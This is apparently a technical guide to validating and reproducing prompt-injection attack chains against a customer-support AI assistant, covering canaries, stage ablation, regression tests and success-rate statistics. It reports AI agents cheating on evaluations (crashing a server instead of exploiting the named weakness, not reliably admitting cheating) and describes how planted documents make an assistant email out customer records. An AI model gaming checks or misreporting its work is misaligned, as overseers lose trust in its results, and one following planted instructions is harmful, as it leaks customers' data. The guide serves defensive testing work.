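An attacking agent that can run code may find a way to satisfy the judge without breaking the application. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives examples from CAISI's logs of agents doing coding and hacking tasks. In the benchmark CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit one named weakness in a server, and a script checks for an effect such as a crash. In one case, GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The script recorded a success although the agent had never used the named weakness. At least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs contained a success of this kind. In two other benchmarks, known shortcuts accounted for at most 0.3% of the logs.

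Those agents were being evaluated, but software that attacks an application is scored in much the same way. More recent models also look for shortcuts. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested for cheating in cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably report it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. Asking an attacking agent whether its finding is real is therefore a poor check.

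Even a canary can produce a false finding if the attacking agent can read it somewhere else. CAISI once accidentally left the answer to a hacking task in a configuration file, where agents found it. If an agent found the canary's account number in such a file, it could put the number in a ticket and get the assistant to quote the ticket in an email. The test mail server would then receive the canary, though the assistant had only repeated what the agent supplied. An agent with direct access to the mail server could send the number without involving the assistant.

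The company can prevent both by creating a new canary for each run, storing it only in the assistant's documents, and blocking the attacking agent's access to the mail server, the logs and the judge's code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends similar protection for scoring files, and extra checks hidden from the agent. For the support assistant, one such check could search every incoming ticket for the canary's number, which no ticket should contain before a leak.

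A finding can still be real when the attack succeeds in an unexpected way. CAISI now tells agents that they fail if they crash the server without using the named weakness. That rule makes sense for measuring whether an agent can exploit a particular weakness, but the company wants to know about any way to get records out. If the agent reaches the canary by an unplanned route that a customer could also take, the finding is real and only its explanation needs correcting. Success by a route that depends on access only the testers have is not evidence about the assistant.

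Finding such cases requires reviewing transcripts, and long runs produce too many for people to read in full. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several models read each transcript alongside the intended solution, which made their reviews more reliable. Each model rates its confidence, from 1 to 10, that the transcript contains cheating, and the system flags transcripts that average at least 5. People checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI published, but the system may have missed others, so the published rates are minimums.

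### A procedure for validating a finding

If the attack software reports that its three-stage chain extracted the canary record from the support assistant, the testers can check this in six steps.

1. State the violated rule. Anyone can check the claim that the assistant sent a customer record to an outside address, whereas "the attacker manipulated the assistant" is too vague to check.
2. Confirm the effect outside the model's own words. The testers find the email on the test mail server and match its recipient, time and account number to the tool call. They disregard what the assistant and the attacking agent claim to have done.
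3. Repeat the attack from a clean state. They restore the documents, memory and mailboxes, create a new canary and run the chain again.
4. Remove each stage in turn to see whether the chain needs it.
5. Run a harmless control. With an ordinary request of similar length in place of the attack text, the record should stay inside the company and the judge should report nothing.
6. Rate the impact.

If the chain works only in the original environment, it may depend on something left over from an earlier attempt, such as a planted document. A real attacker could plant that document too, so the testers should add planting it as a stage in the chain and try again. If the leak never happens again, the email on the mail server still proves it happened once, but the testers don't yet know why.

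A harmless control can't show whether the judge misses leaks. The testers can check this by mailing out the canary themselves and confirming that the judge reports it.

Stage removal is the step most specific to chains. Software that has completed three stages in order will report a three-stage chain even if the last ticket would have worked alone. To check, testers leave out one stage, delete anything it added to the record, and run the rest from a clean state. The results below are invented.

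| What the testers remove | Runs in which the canary leaks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 10 | The full chain works |
| Learning the tools' names | 5 of 10 | This stage is probably unnecessary |
| Influencing a document | 0 of 10 | The chain needs this stage |
| Returning the confirmation code | 0 of 10 | The chain needs this step |

If the document made no difference and the chain worked 60% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the difference between five successes and six is real, so learning the tools' names might still help a little. But the company now knows that it can stop the attack by preventing customers from influencing documents, and that hiding the tools' names probably wouldn't be enough.

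Removing one stage at a time can mislead when two stages do the same job. Suppose the chain planted its instruction in both an attachment and a profile note, and either would have been enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the testers might conclude that the chain needs neither. They should also test the chain with both removed.

Testers should record a finding's impact rating separately from how sure they are that the finding is real. The impact rating depends on who could carry out the attack, what they would gain and how often it would work. For example, testers may be certain that the assistant reveals the names of its tools, but this is a minor problem. If they are only fairly sure that a ticket can make the assistant email out another customer's record, the company should still consider switching off the email tool until they have checked.

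## How chained results can be reproduced and reused

Once the testers have confirmed that the canary leaked, other people will want to reproduce the leak. The developers need to see it happen to fix it, an auditor may want more than the testers' word, and a later release could bring the weakness back. These people may mean different things by "reproduce", so a chain can pass one person's check and fail another's.

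### Four kinds of reproduction

| Check | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the saved record | The leak happened once, as reported | Whether it would happen again |
| Send the same inputs again | Those exact inputs still work on this configuration | Whether the attack depends on details of one customer, document or session |
| Run the same chain with fresh details | The weakness isn't specific to the original record or session | How hard it is to discover |
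| Run a new search from nothing | An attacker with similar software and budget could find the weakness | Whether other kinds of attacker would find it |

Resending the same inputs is the simplest of the three live checks, but a chain can fail on replay even though the weakness is still there. For example, if the testers resend the old confirmation code, the assistant rejects it. They have to keep the chain's structure and fill in the new code, a new canary and the new document's address.

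A failed search is also weak evidence that the vulnerability is gone. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 60 chance of finding the chain, testers need about 180 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it again.

Published searches occasionally give enough detail to estimate such a rate. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a research nonprofit, describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four models. They produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. If each came from a different attack, a new random search of 100 attacks would almost certainly find a universal jailbreak on Grok and would find one on Gemini about 84% of the time. These attacks targeted bare models, and a search for a three-stage chain would probably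 succeed much less consistently.

### Why the same chain gives different results

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, does little to make a chained test repeatable.

| Source of variation | In the support-assistant test | Does a seed control it? | What helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in the target | The same ticket gets a different reply | Partly, if the provider accepts one | Repeating the run |
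| Sampling in the attack model | The next ticket has different wording | Only if the model receives identical replies | Saving every ticket |
| Sampling in the judge | The same reply gets a different verdict | Partly | Saving verdicts and judging the same replies again |
| Model updates | The provider changes the model behind an unchanged name | No | Using a dated version, and resending a few standard tickets before each run |
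| Application data and memory | An earlier ticket is still in memory | No | Restoring a snapshot |
| Tool timing | The ticket arrives before the search index includes the planted document | No | Logging times and waiting for the index |
| Outside content | A web page has changed | No | Serving a saved copy |

A provider that accepts a seed may still not guarantee identical output, because the hardware can perform the same arithmetic in a slightly different order. In an adaptive test, one changed word in an early reply can alter every later message, because the attack model takes that reply as input. It may then write a different ticket even with its own seed fixed, and the router may choose a different stage.

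Updates can change results more than any other factor. VentureBeat reports that outside testers first measured an attack success rate of 89% on GPT-5, then below 1% within two weeks of patching. An auditor who repeated those attacks a month later could easily have concluded that the original testers were wrong.

An assistant's memory can make attack results hard to reproduce. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email his assistant and try to extract a file of secrets. More than 6,000 emails arrived, and the file never leaked. But when the first emails in a batch were obvious attacks, the assistant was more likely to treat the rest as suspicious, so Irarrázaval had to give each email a fresh context. After about 500 emails, the assistant also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. The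 emails were therefore not independent trials of one system, and an attack that failed late in the experiment might have worked on the first day.

### What a chained test has to record

Somebody who wasn't there should be able to tell from the record what happened, rebuild the starting conditions and see how much searching came before the finding.

| Item | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Versions | The application's code, the dated model names, the tools, the attack software and any benchmark |
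| Settings | System prompts, temperature, reasoning mode, permissions and active filters, for the target, attacker and judge |
| Messages | Every input and response in full, including retrieved text |
| Tool calls | Arguments, results, errors and times |
| State snapshots | Documents, memory, mailboxes and open sessions before each stage |
| Routing decisions | The chosen stage, the rejected ones and their scores |
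| Judge outputs | The verdict, the evidence for it and the judge's instructions |
| Failed runs | Everything above, for attempts that found nothing or crashed |
| Total budget | Queries, tokens, money and staff time, including abandoned searches |

Settings deserve this much detail because changing one can halve an attack's success rate. Cisco tested 15 models with attacks spread over several messages. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when the testers switched on its reasoning mode. With roughly 100 conversations per model, chance can't explain that gap. Cisco (2026) calls safety "configuration-contingent", so readers can't tell which configuration was tested if a report gives only the model's name.

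Two teams can both report a score on "AgentDojo" after giving their agents different tasks, so the benchmark's name alone doesn't identify what was tested. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, modified AgentDojo to make *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which runs in Inspect, the UK institute's framework for evaluating language models. The US institute fixed bugs in the original tasks, removed some poor ones, and added attacks that steal data in bulk or run code in a terminal. The original now includes most of the fixes and the data-theft tasks.

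Testers can easily omit rejected routes and their scores from the record of a run. If the router gave the attachment route a score of 0.51 and the profile route 0.50, a new run could easily take the profile route instead. Without the scores, a reader might think the software had changed. If the attachment route had scored 0.90, the same switch would need an explanation.

Full transcripts also let people answer questions that arise after the run. After agents in its cyber tests acted against real outsiders, AISI reviewed its old evaluations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts.

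Recording the budget matters most when a search finds nothing. The FAR.AI search found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the organisation puts the cost of finding one above $14,200. That is far more informative than "no vulnerabilities found", but the true average cost could be lower, because a search can be unlucky. If discoveries come at random, one for every $\mu$ dollars on average, the chance of finding none after spending $C$ is

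$$e^{-C/\mu}.$$

This is 5% when $\mu$ is about a third of $C$, so an average cost of about $4,700 would be just compatible with the result at the 95% level.

### How sure 20 repeats can make anyone

Suppose the testers run the chain 20 times with fresh details, each time from a clean copy of the support assistant, and the canary leaks seven times. The observed rate $\hat{p}$ is 35%, but another 20 runs would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a good way to express this uncertainty for small samples. With $n$ runs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

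$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For seven successes in 20 runs, the interval is about 18% to 57%. The testers can say that the chain works repeatedly, but not whether its success rate is closer to one in five or one in two. In the earlier check that removed stages, the complete chain leaked the canary in six of ten runs. The lower rate with fresh details doesn't show that they made the chain less reliable, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if they had no effect.

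Now suppose the developers change the assistant and the same chain fails 20 times out of 20. The highest success rate that fits this result, at the one-sided 95% level, comes from solving

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05,$$

which gives about 14%. Twenty failures therefore can't rule out an attack that works one time in eight. About 300 failures in a row would bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 would bring it to 0.1%. The change from seven successes to none is nevertheless good evidence that the developers did something useful, since an equally effective attack would produce so uneven a split less than 1% of the time.

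These figures should leave out the run that discovered the chain. A search stops when an attempt succeeds, so that run always counts as a success. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report in *REPRO* a 100% success rate on 36 models and explain that their search halts when its own judge accepts a prompt. The rate therefore shows that each search succeeded within its budget, not that the prompts it found would always work. If a search tries 24 different tickets that each work 5% of the time, it has a 71% chance of finding one that succeeds. Sending that ticket another 20 times would produce no leak in more than a third of cases.

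The intervals also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of the automatic safety check in Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If those were 720 independent runs, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. Rehberger's attack with the downloaded archive then succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the 0.4% describes the 72 scenarios and Rehberger's attack wasn't one of them. Chouldechova and colleagues make the general point that confidence intervals for success rates deal with sampling variation, and that a larger sample won't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

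### Measuring each stage from a saved state

Running a whole chain again and again wastes attempts if the first stage often fails. With snapshots, the testers can instead restore the support assistant to the point just before a stage and repeat only that stage. The chain's overall success rate is the product of the stages' rates:

$$P = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2),$$

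where $S_1$ means that the first stage succeeds, and $P(S_2 \mid S_1)$ is the chance that the second stage succeeds once the first has.

This helps most with rare attacks. Suppose each of three stages works 10% of the time, so the complete chain works one time in 1,000. With a budget of 300 stage attempts, testers could start the chain about 270 times, but there would be a 76% chance that it never finished. If they instead spent 100 attempts on each stage, they would see about ten successes per stage. They could then estimate the overall rate to within a factor of two or three, and they would know which stage to fix.

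The formula is always true, but testers can easily put the wrong numbers into it. Suppose the document stage can succeed in two ways, equally often. In one, the assistant retrieves the full planted instruction, and the email stage then works 90% of the time. In the other, it retrieves only a fragment, and the email stage works 10% of the time. The email stage's average success rate is therefore 50%. But nine out of ten complete chains will have gone through the full retrieval, so a snapshot from a successful chain will usually contain the full instruction. Testers who use only such a snapshot will measure a rate of 90% for the email stage. If the first two stages have rates of 50% and 40%, they will estimate the whole chain's success rate at 18%, when the true figure is 10%.

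They can avoid this by taking snapshots from several separate successes of the document stage, including some where the email stage later failed.

Multiplying averages across different installations can cause the opposite error. If the company runs the assistant for several clients, each stage might work 80% of the time for half of them and 20% for the other half. Each stage then averages 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The chain's true average is 26%, because nearly all the successes occur with the first group. Testers can avoid this error by calculating the chain's rate for each client before averaging.

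A snapshot can also remove an obstacle that a real attack would face. If the confirmation code expires after two minutes, testers who freeze the clock will miss every case where the attack fails because it is too slow. Testers still need some full runs from the beginning to check that the stages work together.

### From a finding to a scripted test

An adaptive search takes a lot of resources to check every new version of the assistant for a weakness the company already knows about. A regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned, can do this with fixed inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest using discovered attacks this way, in a growing collection for testing defences.

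Suppose the attack software took nine messages to get the canary out. The testers could convert the chain as follows.

1. They remove what it doesn't need. The earlier checks suggested that learning the tools' names was unnecessary, so the first stage goes. They then try removing the remaining messages one at a time. This leaves a planted document, one ticket and one confirmation message.
2. They replace the details that change with blanks for the canary, the document's address and the outside recipient.
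3. They make the test copy issue a confirmation code that they know beforehand. All the inputs now exist before the run, so the test is scripted. A separate test checks that the real code still works properly.
4. They define failure as the canary reaching the test mail server.
5. They add an ordinary customer request that the assistant must still answer, because an assistant that ignores every document would pass the security test but be useless.

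Removing messages may make the test weaker than the original attack, because a few repeats won't show that a message raises the success rate from 20% to 35%. The testers should therefore measure the final version's success rate on the old, vulnerable assistant. If it still works 35% of the time, seven repeats have about a 95% chance of producing at least one leak. If the true rate is only 18%, the bottom of the interval, they need 16 repeats for the same chance.

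Testers can then use variants of the attack to check how much a fix covers. Five wordings, three places to plant the instruction (an attachment, a customer profile and an internal document) and two ways to send data out (an email and the web address of an image) make 30 versions. Running each version 16 times gives 480 runs. The testers should hide at least two of the wordings from the developers.

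Some companies already generate tests from known attacks. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, turns attack chains from the company's own threat research into synthetic cases set in ordinary business tasks. Public competitions are another source. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 contest with 1.8 million attacks, from which the organisers made a benchmark of 4,700. A company could not easily produce collections this large itself, but it still has to adapt the attacks to its own tools and documents.

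### When a pass is misleading

Suppose the developers add a filter and the original chain stops working. These hypothetical results would show that the company still has a problem.

| Test after the fix | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording in the original place | 0 leaks in 20 runs | The filter stops this attack, at least most of the time |
| New wording in the original place | 6 leaks in 20 runs | The filter recognises the old wording |
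| Original wording in a customer profile | 7 leaks in 20 runs | The filter doesn't check profiles |
| A direct call to the email tool with the canary and an outside address | The email goes out | No code enforces the rule |

Researchers at Salt Labs found a similar problem with the AI agent Manus, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The agent detected a hidden instruction in an email and warned its owner. When the researchers hid code in an unusual encoding, the agent ran the code before giving the warning. The company behind Manus has since fixed the flaw, but a regression test that used only the first email would have passed both before and after the fix.

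The direct call in the table's last row doesn't involve the model, so the testers need to run it only a few times. If the email tool blocks customer records from being sent to outside addresses, rewording the ticket won't change that. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe recent work as converging on defences like this, which enforce security outside the model instead of training it to refuse. The company should prefer such a fix where it can, but it still has to test the other ways data can get out, such as through an image's web address.

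A new adaptive search is worth running when the old attacks are no longer a good guide to what an attacker would try. This is the case after a fix that works by recognising suspicious text, since an attacker will try other text. It is also the case when the assistant gets a different model, a new tool or a new source of documents, or when someone publishes a new technique that applies to it. If only the wording of the assistant's greeting has changed, the scripted tests are probably enough.

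Testers should give the new search information about the fix and a larger budget than the search that found the original chain. One discovery after 60 attempts is a poor estimate of the average number needed, so even 180 attempts may be too few. If the search finds nothing, the testers should report its budget and what information it received, including whether that included the assistant's tool calls.

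### Comparing models with an adaptive attack

Reproduction is harder when testers compare several models. To isolate the model's effect, they need to keep everything else the same, but an adaptive attacker writes different messages for each model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an "adaptive, isolated-variable" method based on a study of 14 models, published in the security magazine eSecurity Planet.

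Testers can combine the aims in two ways. They can develop attacks adaptively, freeze them and send the same texts to every model, which isolates each model's response to those attacks. Or they can run a fresh search against each model with the same attack software, judge and budget, which holds the attacker's resources fixed while the attacks vary. The invented results below show why the choice matters.

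| Attack developed against | Success on model A | Success on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 10% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% |

If the testers reused only the attack developed on model A, model B would look seven times as safe. With a fresh search for each model, the attack success rates are much closer, at 70% and 60%. Reporting all four numbers shows that both models are vulnerable and that the attack developed on B transfers better than the one developed on A.

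To check the 14-model study, a reader would need the frozen texts or the search logs for each model, along with the number of attempts and the judge's instructions. The success rates alone wouldn't be enough, since a model could score badly because the attack software happened to start with an attack that worked well against it. Salbego, the study's author, also has a commercial interest as the founder and chief executive of ClawSecure, which sells security products for AI agents, and leads its red team. The method addresses a real problem and shouldn't be dismissed because of this interest, but a company shouldn't choose a model based on the study unless people outside ClawSecure can repeat it.

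The security company Gray Swan has a benchmark that uses a fixed set of attacks. The set has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios after the removal of duplicates, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results can be used to compare the two models on those attacks, but they can't show how the models would fare against a search for attacks aimed at each one.

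NEAR AI and its partner FailSafe take the second approach. Their open-source AttackBench ran 52 scenarios on four models in three agent frameworks, using an attack model that adapts between attempts. Because the tool is public, others can repeat the search, change only the framework and see whether the results hold. The attack texts will probably differ each time, so they need to compare success rates over many searches.

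### How much of a chain to publish

Other researchers can check a chain most easily if the testers publish all of it, but criminals can then use it too. In the 2025 competition, one attack text worked 58% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An attack text that a company publishes from tests of its own assistant could therefore also work against other companies' products.

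Waiting for a fix reduces this risk when one provider runs the model and can patch it for everyone. It helps less with open-weight models because users run their own copies and may never update them. These models also tend to be easier to attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers compromised an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

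Publication can also cost the testers a useful regression test, once developers train on the text or add it to a filter.

Nobody can verify a success rate when the testers withhold both the attack and the logs. Even public results can go unchecked for some time. Promptfoo's public catalogue of weaknesses includes a jailbreak that worked on four of 30 prompt pairs, with a label saying that the paper reported this result and nobody has independently verified it. The catalogue advises anyone reproducing the jailbreak to use the paper's data and code in isolation. The label is helpful, and the denominator also helps because it lets readers estimate the uncertainty. By the Wilson formula, four in 30 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

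The company behind the support assistant could publish the violated rule, the stages, the configuration, the number of runs and the total budget, but leave out the attack text. Outsiders could then judge whether the claim is plausible and look for similar weaknesses, though they couldn't repeat the exact attack. An independent tester could receive the full record under a confidentiality agreement, run the chain with a fresh canary on a restored copy of the assistant, and publish only the number of leaks.

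The company needs to decide separately whether to release the search software, because the software could quickly find another chain even though the patched one may be harmless. If the company wants others to repeat its search, it could first give the software to the affected developers, and publish a version that works only against a mock assistant with invented records.
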